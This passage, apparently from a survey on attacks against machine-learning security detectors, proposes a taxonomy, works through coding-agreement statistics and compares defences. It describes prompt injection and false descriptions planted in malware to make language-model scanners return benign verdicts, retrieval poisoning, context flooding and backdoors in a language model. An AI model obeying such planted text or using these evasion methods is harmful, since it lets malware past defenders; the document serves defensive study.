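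Adding one or two poisoned documents had no effect on the score, which the researchers attribute to the clean documents retrieved alongside them. They also tried prompt injection by adding instructions to a retrieved document. This flipped the label in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases when the model saw four other documents, and in 35% to 55% when it saw only that one. The defence relies on reordering the documents, so it can't help when there is only one.

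These figures come from a weak detector. On the same flows, a conventional model made of decision trees scored 0.678 with no attack. The researchers also calibrated the defence on a clean store, which a real defender might not have.

The verdict now depends on the item x, the parameters θ and a store K:

f(x; θ, K)

K is data, but it is neither the item being classified nor part of the set D that produced θ. Under a strict reading, the attack therefore falls outside the data-level category, which covers only inputs and training examples. The category could easily be extended to include K, because the nearest-neighbour spam filter described earlier also looks up labelled examples when it classifies an email, and those examples are its training set.

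Calling the poisoning of a knowledge database a training-data attack obscures when it takes effect and when it stops. A poisoned document can affect the next verdict without retraining, and deleting it ends the effect immediately. Retraining the language model but keeping the database would not fix the problem. Banerjee and colleagues list the knowledge database as a separate asset from the training data and the model. A third data-level subtype, "reference data", would keep that distinction.

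### Files that the detector and the computer read differently

A detector's feature extractor and the computer that runs a file may not read the same parts of it. In a comment under Schneier's post, Clive Robinson lists four possibilities for any piece of text in a file: both the AI and the program interpreter read it, only the AI does, only the interpreter does, or neither does. An attacker can put benign-looking material where only the detector reads it, or malicious code where only the computer does.

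The planted comments are an example of the first approach, since the computer skips them. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with compiled Linux programs by adding text that analysis tools read but the operating system never loads into memory. ESET gives an example of the second approach, warning that a scanner may cut off an awkwardly structured file or read only part of it.

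Suppose the toy detector's extractor reads only the beginning of each file, and an attacker moves the suspicious call and the packed code to the end. The extractor then marks all four features as absent, so the file scores −1.0 and passes. With correct features it would have scored 2.5. The attacker changed only the file, so this too fits the existing definition of an input attack.

But the label suggests that the model made a mistake, when it correctly scored the numbers it received. A defender who added this file to the training set as malware would teach the model that a file with none of the four features is suspicious. That would produce false positives and leave the extractor unrepaired. The record should name the extractor as the weak component.

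This group has no clear boundary. The Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues added code that never runs, so there too the detector reads something the computer ignores. A developer can fix an extractor that stops too early, but no extractor can determine in every case whether a piece of code will run.

### Overloaded processors and overloaded analysts

Some attackers try to use up the detector's capacity. ESET mentions a software package whose main file repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) before the model reached the malicious script. This is an input attack because the attacker wants that particular file to evade detection.

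An attacker could also slow the detector down for everyone. Apurba and colleagues' retrieval-based detector needed about 1.9 seconds per flow on one graphics processor. If it handled one flow at a time, it could classify about 45,000 a day, while a large company's network carries millions. An attacker who made it process another 45,000 flows would occupy one processor for a full day. The researchers recommend putting a faster conventional detector in front of it, in which case the attacker would need traffic that the first detector passes on.

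Here the attacker wants to maximise the total time the detector spends on the items, and doesn't care about their verdicts. The assignment rule still classifies this as an input attack, because the attacker supplies only items. But the usual test for input attacks compares the verdicts on an altered item and its original, so it would miss this one. The harm is that other people's items wait in a queue or go through unchecked.

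An alert flood does the same thing to people. In an invented example, a detector raises 100 alerts a day, one of them for a real intrusion. Analysts have time to check 120, so they find it. If the attacker sends 1,100 harmless items that also trigger alerts, analysts who check 120 of the 1,200 alerts at random have only a 10% chance of finding the intrusion. The detector flags the intrusion correctly in both cases. The attacker could even build the flood from old malware, so that the alerts it triggered were correct too.

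Calling this an input attack would lead an investigator to look for a disguised item that got past the model, when no such item exists. "Alert queue overloaded, through submitted items" is a clearer record. ESET raises the related possibility that an attacker could cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human approval.

### Attacks that avoid the model

Attackers can also disable a detector without altering its model. ESET has documented tools known as EDR killers, which attack the security software on a computer directly. The model's parameters stay intact, and restarting the detector restores it. "Model-level" could be defined to include these attacks, since a detector that isn't running can't use its model, but defenders could then no longer use the label to decide whether to distrust the model's verdicts.

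An attacker got a malicious package for JavaScript developers past public databases just by publishing new versions. Koi Security found that the databases had listed version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024. They listed only that version number, so they didn't flag the new versions, which had the same malicious behaviour. The package was still available in December 2025, when The Hacker News (2025) put its downloads at 18,988.

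The later version also contained a sentence telling AI scanners that the code was legitimate. Koi Security doesn't know whether this fooled any scanner, but the sentence triggered Koi's own scanner, which looks for attempts at manipulation. The package therefore needs two entries, one for an input attack aimed at language models and one for avoiding a version list, which belongs outside the categories. A survey that left out cases like the second would make attacks on models look more important than they are.

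### What a correct category leaves out

A category describes only what the attacker changed, even when the attack fits it well. The label "data-level, input attack" is correct for the Check Point sample but leaves out everything in this table.

| Fact | Entry for the Check Point sample |
|---|---|
| Goal | A clean verdict, judging by the planted text |
| Knowledge | Only that a language model might read the file |
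| Feasibility | Shown, since the text is in a real program |
| Cost | A few sentences of text |
| Stage | While a scanner or analyst examines the program |
| Result | Failed against both models tested |

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, presents the fullest alternative for intrusion detectors. They describe an attacker's power over five elements of the system and judge how realistic each degree of power is.

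| Element | More realistic | Less realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No access | Reading or changing a vendor's data |
| Features | Good guesses about some of them | Complete knowledge |
| Trained model | No knowledge | Full knowledge |
| Feedback | None, or a few uncertain answers | Unlimited answers from the target |
| Point of change | Real traffic | Features, after extraction |

Attackers have difficulty getting feedback because an intrusion detector sends its alerts to the administrators, and every test creates more suspicious traffic. An attacker who can buy the same product can experiment freely, but still has to imitate the target's network and settings.

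Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues applied this model to 39 published attacks, of which 35 took place after training and would be input attacks here. Of these, 17 assumed full knowledge of the trained model, and only five altered real traffic. Sorting these attacks by category would put nearly all of them together and hide these differences, which matter most to a defender.

In their case studies, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues consider the less successful of two input attacks more realistic. The attacker altered real traffic in both. In the attack by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, the attacker knew only some of the detector's features and reduced its detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. In the attack by Wu and colleagues, the attacker got past a botnet detector almost 80% of the time but had to query it dozens of times.

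Their model has gaps too. It excludes direct changes to the detector, on the grounds that an attacker with that much control would have easier ways to do damage. But Costales and colleagues argued that altered weights may go unnoticed for much longer than a disabled detector. The model also treats poisoning through new traffic as infeasible unless the attacker can read the training set and confirm that the samples are in it. The attacker in *ANTIDOTE* succeeded in experiments without such access, and a real attacker might accept not knowing whether the samples were included.

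The ratings also depend on the kind of detector. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues describe an attack on a phishing detector built into Chrome. Anyone could visit a test page and see whether the browser gave a warning, so the attackers had unlimited feedback. They altered one page until its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

### Two input attacks with very different results

Choi and colleagues compared two attacks that are alike in almost every respect but had very different success rates. Before the attacks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs to be malicious. One attack added an instruction for the model to change its verdict, but changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign. The other added a false but coherent description of the program as a security product whose normal work would explain its suspicious behaviour, and changed 30 of the 35 to benign.

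Both attacks change the same files and have the same goal, and neither requires access to the model's parameters or training data. The five elements in the model of Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues would barely distinguish them either. A defender has to test them to learn which is more dangerous, so a record of an attack should include the measured result as well as the attacker's powers.

Anyone reporting the result also has to name the detector, because the effect varies. Against GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, the false account often lowered the severity of the verdict or the model's confidence without changing the label. Prompting the model to verify claims roughly halved the number of benign verdicts, but it still labeled 43% of the malicious programs benign.

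Fetterman argues that attackers have to write such text in plain language, so defenders can always detect it. This is convincing for text that gives orders, because ordinary programs have little reason to contain it, but less convincing for false product descriptions. Legitimate security products also contain descriptions, so a scanner may easily find the text but be unable to determine whether it is true.

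### Whether a coarse scheme is enough

A defender of the three categories could reply that they are useful because they leave so much out. An investigator with an altered file can usually tell what the attacker changed, but may never learn what the attacker knew or how many attempts they made. The finer model also has many possible combinations. If access to training data can be none, read, write or both, knowledge of the features and of the model can each take three values, feedback can take three and the point of change two, there are

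4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216

combinations for 39 published attacks. Most would be empty, and comparing groups of one or two studies would show very little.

This is a good argument for using the categories as headings, but not for using them to rank risks, since the two attacks on Gemini share a heading and one of them failed every time. It also doesn't justify forcing every case under a heading. Adding "reference data" as a subtype and "surrounding system" as an entry outside the categories would cover most of the awkward cases above and keep the scheme short.

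The attacker's goal, knowledge and costs can go in separate fields that allow "unknown" as an answer. An investigator can then enter the category on the first day and fill in the other fields if evidence turns up.

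## Classifying published studies and incidents, and checking the result

People who classify several hundred studies or incidents usually publish totals rather than an explanation of each choice. Readers can't tell from a total how many of the choices were close, so they need to know that the coders (the people assigning the categories) followed written rules, and how often two coders independently chose the same category.

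### Papers, attacks or experiments

Coders first have to decide what counts as one case. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed attacks on models that take rows of features as input, as many malware and intrusion detectors do. It found 61 attacks in 53 papers, so a category's share of the papers can differ from its share of the attacks. Totals can be wrong even when the unit is clear. The review's four groups of attacks by search method add up to 63 rather than 61.

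Alsaidlani and colleagues' review of 50 studies of industrial networks, 28 of which concern attacks, has a similar problem. Its tables list 29 attacks, apparently because one study of a model that analyses sound appears under two headings. The review reports that 21% of the 28 studies assumed a purely black-box attacker, which matches six entries in the tables. Counting the sound study once leaves five studies, or 18%.

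For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed 88 papers and assigned each to one attack family. If a paper combined two, they recorded the one it emphasised more. They therefore list *A Tale of Evil Twins* under poisoning, although it designs the altered input and the corrupted model together. This is reasonable in a survey of main topics, but readers can't count hybrids from the list.

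The attack is usually the best unit for counting how many cases fall at each level. Two attacks can count as the same if they need the same direct changes, even if their search methods differ. Each entry should also name its source paper, so that readers can count papers instead. Counting experiments suits questions about success rates, but a paper that tests one attack on ten datasets would then count ten times.

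An incident such as the malicious JavaScript package can also contain more than one attack, so each attack needs its own entry.

### Writing and piloting the rules

The coders then need a codebook, a short document that defines each category and explains how to handle doubtful cases. Here it would contain the assignment rule, the removal test for hybrids, and a clear example and a near miss for each category. It also needs entries for "undetermined" and "outside the categories", or coders will force awkward cases into whichever category seems closest.

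Coders should copy out the words in the source that describe what the attacker changed. If they can't find any, they shouldn't guess. Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) followed a similar rule in *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, their review of security uses of generative adversarial networks. If a publication's full text didn't support a specific threat, they recorded the threat as general or unspecified.

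*A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) gives criteria for judging the categories themselves. Each case should fit exactly one category in each dimension. A taxonomy should also be concise, robust (able to separate cases that differ in important ways), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

The three levels are concise, and they are extendible because coders can add "reference data" as a subtype without changing older records. They are comprehensive only if the codebook has an entry for attacks on the surrounding system. They are less clearly robust, because if nearly every case is data-level, the categories barely distinguish between cases, so coders should record input attacks and training-data attacks separately.

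In a pilot, both coders use the codebook to classify perhaps 20 papers, some chosen at random and some because they look difficult. They then compare answers and rewrite any rule they interpreted differently. Nickerson and colleagues consider a taxonomy finished only when, among other conditions, the last round added no new categories and every category contains at least one case. The final agreement figure should exclude the pilot papers because the coders have already discussed them.

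### Measuring agreement on 100 papers

Suppose two coders, A and B, independently classify 100 papers that each describe one attack. The numbers are invented. Each row shows how B classified the papers that A put in one category.

| | B: input | B: training | B: model | B: hybrid | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: input | 54 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| A: training | 0 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| A: model | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
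| A: hybrid | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| B's total | 56 | 18 | 8 | 18 | 100 |

The coders agree on the papers along the diagonal, which number 54 + 15 + 7 + 6 = 82. But they would agree on some papers even if they assigned labels at random, as long as each used every label as often as in the table. Both would call a paper an input attack 0.60 × 0.56 = 33.6% of the time, for example. Adding up the four categories gives the agreement expected by chance:

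p_e = 0.60 × 0.56 + 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.398

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders achieved. With p_o for the observed agreement,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.82 − 0.398) / (1 − 0.398) ≈ 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 100 papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.83.

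On a widely used scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. A separate calculation for each category shows that the four categories are not equally reliable, but most readers would trust them equally if a review reported only the overall value of 0.70 and described it as "substantial".

| Category | Papers both coders put there | Papers at least one coder put there | Agreement |
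|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 54 | 62 | 87% |
| Training | 15 | 23 | 65% |
| Model | 7 | 11 | 64% |
| Hybrid | 6 | 22 | 27% |

Of the 18 disagreements, 16 involve the hybrid category. The coders agree on 76 of the 78 papers that neither called hybrid. If they only had to decide whether a paper describes a hybrid, they would agree on 84 of the 100 papers, but kappa would fall to 0.34 because most papers don't describe one, so much of that agreement could occur by chance.

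The totals are unreliable too. From the same papers, coder A would report that 10% of the literature concerns hybrid attacks, and coder B would report 18%. If two published reviews differed by that much, readers might look for a trend that doesn't exist.

Kappa can also make the coding look worse than it is. Suppose both coders call the same 92 of 100 papers input attacks, and each calls four of the other eight poisoning, with no overlap. They agree on 92% of the papers, yet kappa is −0.04. That fairly reflects how well they recognise poisoning, but it doesn't mean they can't recognise an input attack. It is best to publish the full table, because readers can calculate any of these figures from it.

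### Settling disagreements

Coder B called 12 papers hybrid that A put elsewhere, while the reverse happened only four times, so B is probably using a broader definition. If the coders reread those 12 papers and find that the four in the training row plant backdoors through data and the five in the input row combine two search methods, the codebook needed a rule that neither counts as hybrid.

Correcting those nine papers raises agreement to 91% and kappa to about 0.84. But the coders have discussed the answers, so 0.84 doesn't measure independent agreement. They need to revise the codebook, classify a new batch separately and report the agreement for that batch. They also need to recheck any earlier papers the revision affects, including those they agreed on, since both coders may have made the same mistake.

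Some disagreements between coders come from the source rather than the codebook. If a federated-learning paper describes a participant only as "malicious", one coder may assume altered data and the other an altered update. A vote wouldn't supply the missing fact, so the right entry is "undetermined". If the source is clear and the coders still disagree, a third person can decide. The record should include both original answers, so later readers can see that between 6 and 22 papers were candidates for the hybrid category.

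### How four reviews checked their coding

Apruzzese and colleagues had two authors read each paper independently and answer 12 questions about it, then discuss the answers in a series of meetings. They went through this process five times. They say some questions caused several debates, such as whether a paper had tested a whole system or only a model. The procedure is careful, but they don't report how often the two readers initially disagreed.

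Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 for deciding which reports belonged in their review. A second reviewer rechecked 62 randomly chosen reports out of 308, and the two reviewers agreed on 60. Because so few reports were rechecked, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 1.00. The kappa doesn't measure whether a second person would have assigned the same threat to each publication, and the reviewers state that they didn't independently assess everything twice.

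Alsaidlani and colleagues derived their seven attack types from the studies themselves and report no double coding. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe their search and selection in detail but don't mention a second coder. None of the four reviews describes a check of how reliable its attack categories are.

### What the reviews counted

The reviews also counted different things, and each left out some attacks before the counting began.

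| Review | Cases | Result | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apruzzese and colleagues | 88 papers | Evasion 46, poisoning 18, membership inference 16, model stealing 8 | Federated learning |
| Alsaidlani and colleagues | 28 attack studies, 29 entries | Gradient-based 9, GAN-generated 5, saliency-based 4, hybrid 4, poisoning 3, reinforcement learning 3, false sensor data 1 | Further studies on a topic already represented |
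| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 61 attacks in 53 papers | Evasion 61 | Poisoning, and attacks that act before feature extraction |
| Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues | 289 publications | General or unspecified threat 196, evasion 18, poisoning or model integrity 2, other conditions 73 | Work that only generates attacks |

Apruzzese and colleagues kept 88 of the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published between 2019 and 2021, and 52% of those 88 are on evasion. Another 24 are on membership inference and model stealing, which change nothing in the detector and so have no level in this classification. Excluding them raises the share of evasion to 72%. A reader who sees only one of these percentages could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

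A reader also can't assume that every "evasion" paper is about attacking inputs or that every "poisoning" paper is about attacking training data. One evasion paper, by Hong and colleagues, describes tampering with the hardware running the model. One poisoning paper, by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, describes altering a model's source code while leaving the training data alone. Under the assignment rule, tampering with the hardware to corrupt the model is model-level, and altering the code is either model-level or hybrid, depending on whether the attack also needs a trigger.

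The confusion arises partly because "evasion" can describe either the attacker's goal or what the attacker changes. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend using the word only for the goal, since someone who poisons a malware detector usually does so to get malware past it. In their own count, however, they use "evasion" in the older sense of misleading a finished model.

Few of the 88 papers concern security detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues say 5% are on malware, phishing or intrusion detection, but they list five papers as using malware data, two as using phishing data and five as using network data. That makes 12, or 14%, although at least one of the network papers is about identifying which websites people visit. They class 11 of the 12 as evasion and one, the backdoor study by Severi and colleagues, as poisoning. Twelve papers are too few to support any claim about what attackers do to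 detectors.

The selection rules in the review of industrial networks make its shares hard to interpret. The main search found 5,198 publications. Where several studies covered the same topic, Alsaidlani and colleagues kept one representative. This avoids repetition but removes evidence of which topics attract the most research. They also searched for phrases such as "adversarial attack", so they could have missed a study that used only "poisoning" or "backdoor".

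Their categories also need recoding. One of the three poisoning entries involves malicious updates in federated learning, which would be model-level if the participant altered the updates directly. Another entry, listed as a GAN-generated attack, has no attacker whose changes a coder could classify. It is a method for producing extra training examples of rare intrusions, and its reported result is a more accurate detector.

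Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed only evasion attacks, so their review doesn't show how common poisoning is. They also excluded attacks that act before an item becomes a row of features, which removes many attacks that start from a real file or packet. Of the 53 papers, 19 are about cybersecurity, and 23 examine whether a real item could have the altered features. Of the 61 attacks, 32 are black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box. In the industrial review, by contrast, half the studies assumed only white-box attackers. The two reviews cover different kinds of work, so neither figure can be taken as the overall share of realistic attacks.

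### Two thirds with no specific threat

The current version of the GAN review covers publications from January 2021 to June 2026. The main threat is general or unspecified in 196 (67.8%) of its 289 publications. Most of these 196 test whether a detector can recognise intrusions or other malicious activity and never consider someone who tries to mislead the detector. The 196 include 179 of the 200 publications whose main purpose is detection.

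Most of the 73 publications in the "other conditions" group concern problems that can arise without an attacker. These include 43 on scarce or unbalanced data, 10 on unknown threats or drift, and 9 on differences between the training data and the deployment environment. The remaining 11 concern privacy leaks.

Evasion is the main threat in 18 of the review's publications, and poisoning or model integrity in 2. Evasion therefore accounts for 6.2% of the whole review but 90% of the publications whose main threat is an attacker altering inputs, training data or the model. Quoting only one of these figures could make evasion look either neglected or dominant. The review puts altered labels, updates and parameters in a single category, so dividing the 2 publications between the data and model levels requires checking the publications themselves.

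Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues assigned one main threat to each publication and recorded others as secondary tags. They note that poisoning appears more often than the total suggests, because some publications address it as a side issue. They also couldn't obtain 410 of the 718 reports they wanted to read in full, so even the 67.8% may not hold for the whole field.

### What practitioners and incident databases report

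Surveys of practitioners, several of which Apruzzese and colleagues summarise, measure concern and preparation more than attacks. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies. Most participants didn't know how to respond to attacks on machine learning, and poisoning worried them most. In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues reported that many developers had never thought about securing their models. In 2022, Bieringer and colleagues found that most of the developers they interviewed didn't understand enough to secure a system in use, though a third felt insecure about attacks on machine learning. Also in 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was to ask why they should bother.

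These answers can't establish how common poisoning is, because a company may fear an attack it has never seen or fail to recognise one it has suffered. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found in 2021 that 41% of mobile apps with learned models left those models unprotected, which shows that the models were easy to copy but not that anyone copied them.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that adversarial examples shouldn't be the first priority because many other, more common attacks already got past detection. Berlin also thought that computing an adversarial example took a criminal little effort compared with building a tool that could produce varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature. This argument reflects conditions in 2022 and would weaken if such tools became easy to build.

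The research company Gartner predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These results don't support the forecast, but they can't disprove it because the database isn't a sample of cyberattacks.

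Keyword searches also miss incidents that people describe in other words. A company that found a blurred logo on a phishing page would probably report phishing, not evasion of an image classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 suspicious pages in a single month of one detector's records, far more than both searches returned.

The case studies in MITRE ATLAS need a different check because they include both exercises, in which researchers or security teams attacked a system to test it, and incidents involving real attackers. An exercise can show that an attack is possible, but not that criminals use it. Even an incident may lack evidence that the attack affected a model, as with the ransomware variants uploaded to VirusTotal. Coders should record whether each case was an exercise or an incident, and whether anyone showed that a model's verdicts changed. MITRE publishes cases because they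 are instructive, so the number of cases under each technique isn't an estimate of how often attackers use it.

### Rare, rarely studied or rarely noticed

A small total can mean that attackers seldom use an attack, that researchers seldom study it, or that victims seldom notice it. For incidents, the expected number of records is roughly

records = attacks × share noticed × share reported × share labelled correctly

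Suppose a group of detectors faces 1,000 input attacks and 50 model-level attacks in one year. The defenders notice 10% of the input attacks and 2% of the model-level attacks, then report and label them all correctly. The database will contain 100 input attacks and one model-level attack. Input attacks will appear 100 times as common as model-level attacks, when they were actually 20 times as common.

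The difference in the share of attacks noticed is invented, but there are good reasons to expect a real one. An input attack often leaves a file or page that an analyst can examine later, while edits in memory and well-made backdoors are much harder to spot. Poisoning may also go unnoticed, because a defender who sees a new model perform worse will usually suspect ordinary drift first.

The number of papers on a type of attack depends on how easy it is to study and how much other people worry about it. Researchers can test an input attack with a public dataset and a model trained on one computer, while a memory-fault attack needs suitable hardware. In over 80% of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed, the researchers attacked models they had built themselves. Poisoning was studied in 3 of the 24 papers from 2020 and 11 of the 41 from 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that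 it rose because a survey by Kumar and colleagues showed that companies were worried about poisoning. If so, the increase reflects companies' fears and is not new evidence of what attackers did.

To find out whether an attack is rare, someone has to look for it in a defined group of systems with a test that would detect it. For example, a company could pick 300 of its detectors at random and compare each model file with the vendor's release. If 1% of its detectors had altered files, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result would therefore be good evidence that fewer than 1% had altered files on the day of the check. The comparison would miss edits made only in memory and backdoors already present in the vendor's release, so the company should report "no altered model files in 300 detectors checked" rather than "model-level attacks are rare".

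## Choosing defences by category

Classifying attacks by what the attacker changes should help a defender decide what to protect. For example, auditing the training set won't stop an attack that changes only the item being judged. Matching defences to categories works well for simple attacks, but it can mislead when one defence affects another or when an attack combines several changes.

### Controls for altered inputs

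The best-known defence against input attacks is adversarial training. The defender alters training items as an attacker would, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on them:

minimise over θ the sum, over all (x, y) in D, of the largest ℓ(x′, y; θ) for x′ in A(x)

Here ℓ is the loss on one item, and A(x) is again the set of changes an attacker can make. For each item, training searches for the altered version with the highest loss, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that loss.

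In the toy detector, malware that unpacked its code and added a certificate field and a common library scored −0.8 and passed. Suppose adversarial training reduces the weights of the two added features to 0. The same file now scores 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, and the detector flags it. But a legitimate packed installer with a certificate, which used to score −0.5, now scores 0.5 and becomes a false positive.

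Input checks run before the model classifies an item. A check might confirm that a certificate is valid, or recalculate a flow's packet rate from its packets and duration. It can then reject the item or correct the feature. These checks take less effort than retraining, but each one covers only the trick its designer anticipated.

### Controls for poisoned training data

Provenance records list who supplied each training example, when, and who labelled it. A defender can use them to remove everything from a suspicious account and retrain, though they don't prevent poisoning. Filtering removes harmful examples before training. Nelson and colleagues identified such examples by measuring how each new email changed a small spam filter's classifications.

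Robust training limits how far a few examples can move the parameters. One form, differentially private training, caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. Researchers developed it to stop models revealing their training data, but it can also weaken a backdoor.

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested this in *AMULET* on a three-billion-parameter language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor by adding a nonsense word to some of the 67,349 training examples. With 67 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 98.9% of the time without the defence and 2.0% of the time with the defence on its stricter setting. Against the defended model, it worked 50.2% of the time with 673 poisoned examples and 98.6% with 3,367. Testing only one of these amounts could therefore have greatly overstated or understated the defence's effectiveness.

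The defence weakens because it limits each example separately, so thousands of examples that push the model in the same direction can still change it substantially. The stricter setting also reduced accuracy on clean reviews from about 96% to between 88% and 90%.

Waheed and colleagues also tested a defence that deletes out-of-place words from both the training data and later inputs. It kept the backdoor's success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% at every poisoning level. A backdoor planted through training data still needs its trigger to appear in the input, so a control on inputs can stop it. The nonsense word used as the trigger was easy to spot, though, and a malware trigger made from values that many real files share would be much harder to remove.

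### Controls for changes to the model

Signing a model file lets a defender detect later changes to it. The signer computes a hash, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. Before loading the model, the detector recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature should cover the architecture and threshold as well as the weights, or an intruder could raise the threshold without invalidating the signature.

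A hash check at loading time misses later edits to the model in memory, so the detector should repeat the check while the model is running. A signature cannot reveal a backdoor added before the model was signed.

Federated learning needs a different control because its parameters are supposed to change. The server can replace the average of the participants' updates with a robust aggregate, such as the median. In the earlier example, three companies sent bias changes of 0, 0 and −7.8. The average was −2.6, but the median was 0, so using the median would have stopped the attack.

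The median works equally well if the harmful update comes from mislabelled files, so it covers both a model-level attack and a data-level one. However, if only one honest company has seen a new malware family, the median discards what that company learned. It also fails if two of the three companies are dishonest.

Defenders who choose controls from a survey need to check which attacks each of its categories includes. *A Comprehensive Review* (2026), which covers network intrusion detectors, classes both altering training data and tampering with the model's internal logic as poisoning, but filtering the data would do nothing against the tampering.

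### Three controls against the toy attacks

Suppose the toy detector has three controls. The input check sets the certificate feature to 0 unless the certificate is valid. The training-data audit retrains the detector with and without each new batch of uploads, then compares verdicts on known malware, including files whose only feature is packed code. The signature check verifies the model's signature whenever the detector loads.

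| Attack | Input check | Training-data audit | Model signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware unpacks its code and adds a fake certificate and a common library | Catches it: score rises from −0.8 to 0.2 | Misses it | Misses it |
| Harmless packed uploads lower the packed-code weight from 1.5 to 0.9 | Misses it | Catches it: packed-only malware falls from 0.5 to −0.1 | Approves the poisoned model |
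| Insider changes the bias from −1.0 to −3.6 after signing | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Supplier changes the certificate weight to −2.5 before signing, and malware adds a fake certificate | Catches it: score rises from 0.0 to 2.5 | Misses it | Approves the edited model |

The first three attacks fit the categories neatly, and one control catches each. The second shows that a signature can't detect poisoning that happened before the file was signed. The defender unknowingly trains on poisoned data, gets a weight of 0.9, and signs the result. Every later signature check passes because nobody has changed the file since.

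An input check catches the fourth attack, a hybrid, even though the supplier tampered with the model. This depends on the trigger, because if the attacker had a valid certificate, the check would leave the feature in place and the malware in both the first and fourth rows would pass.

### What recent intrusion-detection studies tested

Three recent studies report defences for network intrusion detectors. All three tested only input attacks, so they provide no evidence about poisoning, edited models or hybrid attacks.

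| Study | Data | Attacks | Accuracy under attack | Did the attacker adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad, Zakaria and Hassan (2025), in *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness* | CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018 | Six, all altering features | 36% to 81% undefended; about 80% to 84% with single defences | No: attacks came from an undefended substitute model |
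| Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS* | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and UNSW-NB15 | Seven, all altering features | 84.8% on the first dataset, against 80.3% for adversarial training | Yes, in two further tests |
| Saha, Pervaiz and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-guided hybrid framework for adversarially robust deep learning-based network intrusion detection* | Samples derived from UNSW-NB15 | Two main attacks, one single-step and one iterative | 84.92% and 81.75% | No: attacks targeted the classifier, not the check in front of it |

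Awad and colleagues started with a detector that was 98.11% accurate on clean traffic. The strongest attack, which searches for a very small change that causes an error, reduced its accuracy to 36%. They tested four defences: adversarial training, random noise in the training data, softened training labels, and a network that cleans inputs before classification. All four gave similar results.

They also excluded 20 features from the attack to try to keep the altered traffic working. However, they chose these features by their importance to a classifier, which is a poor guide to whether traffic would still work after the other features changed.

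Olukola and Rahimi combined six models and treated disagreement between them, their uncertainty and unusual traffic as signs of tampering. The defence's advantage over adversarial training came entirely from two attacks that add noise or a fixed shift to the features. On the other five attacks, its average accuracy was one percentage point lower than that of adversarial training. They call one of the noise attacks "injection", but it alters inputs and adds nothing to the training set.

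The defence was less accurate on clean traffic than adversarial training (96.3% compared with 99.3%), and its tampering alarm was set to allow 10% false positives. On UNSW-NB15, it did no better than the undefended models, with both near 53% under attack.

The study's adaptive tests are its most useful part but also the easiest to misread, because the attack was probably too weak to test the defence properly. The attacker knew the whole defence and tried to cause errors while keeping the tampering score low, but neither version of the attack lowered that score at all. Against the stronger version, the six models kept 95.8% accuracy without the defence and the defended system kept 94.4%.

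Saha and colleagues call their defence "hybrid" because it combines an input check with adversarial training, not because it targets hybrid attacks. The check reconstructs each input and rejects those it reconstructs badly. Their attack formulas maximise the classifier's error but have no term for keeping the reconstruction accurate. An attacker who knew about the check would try to do both, and the reported 81.75% doesn't show how well the defence would work against such an attacker.

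These results support using adversarial training or input checks against expected threats similar to the attacks tested. Calling a detector "robust" without naming the attack would overstate the results. A broader defence would also need tests against poisoning or false updates, such as those in the federated study *SecureDyn-FL*.

### When adversarial training strengthens a backdoor

A defence against one category of attack can make another attack easier. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained image classifiers on data in which 5% of the examples carried a small trigger. The poisoned images all belonged to the attacker's chosen class, so their labels were correct. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training.

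| Images | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Accuracy on altered inputs, ordinary to adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% | 0% to 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 64.1% | 99.9% | 0% to 48.9% |
| ImageNet (many kinds of object) | 3.9% | 65.4% | 0.1% to 18.4% |

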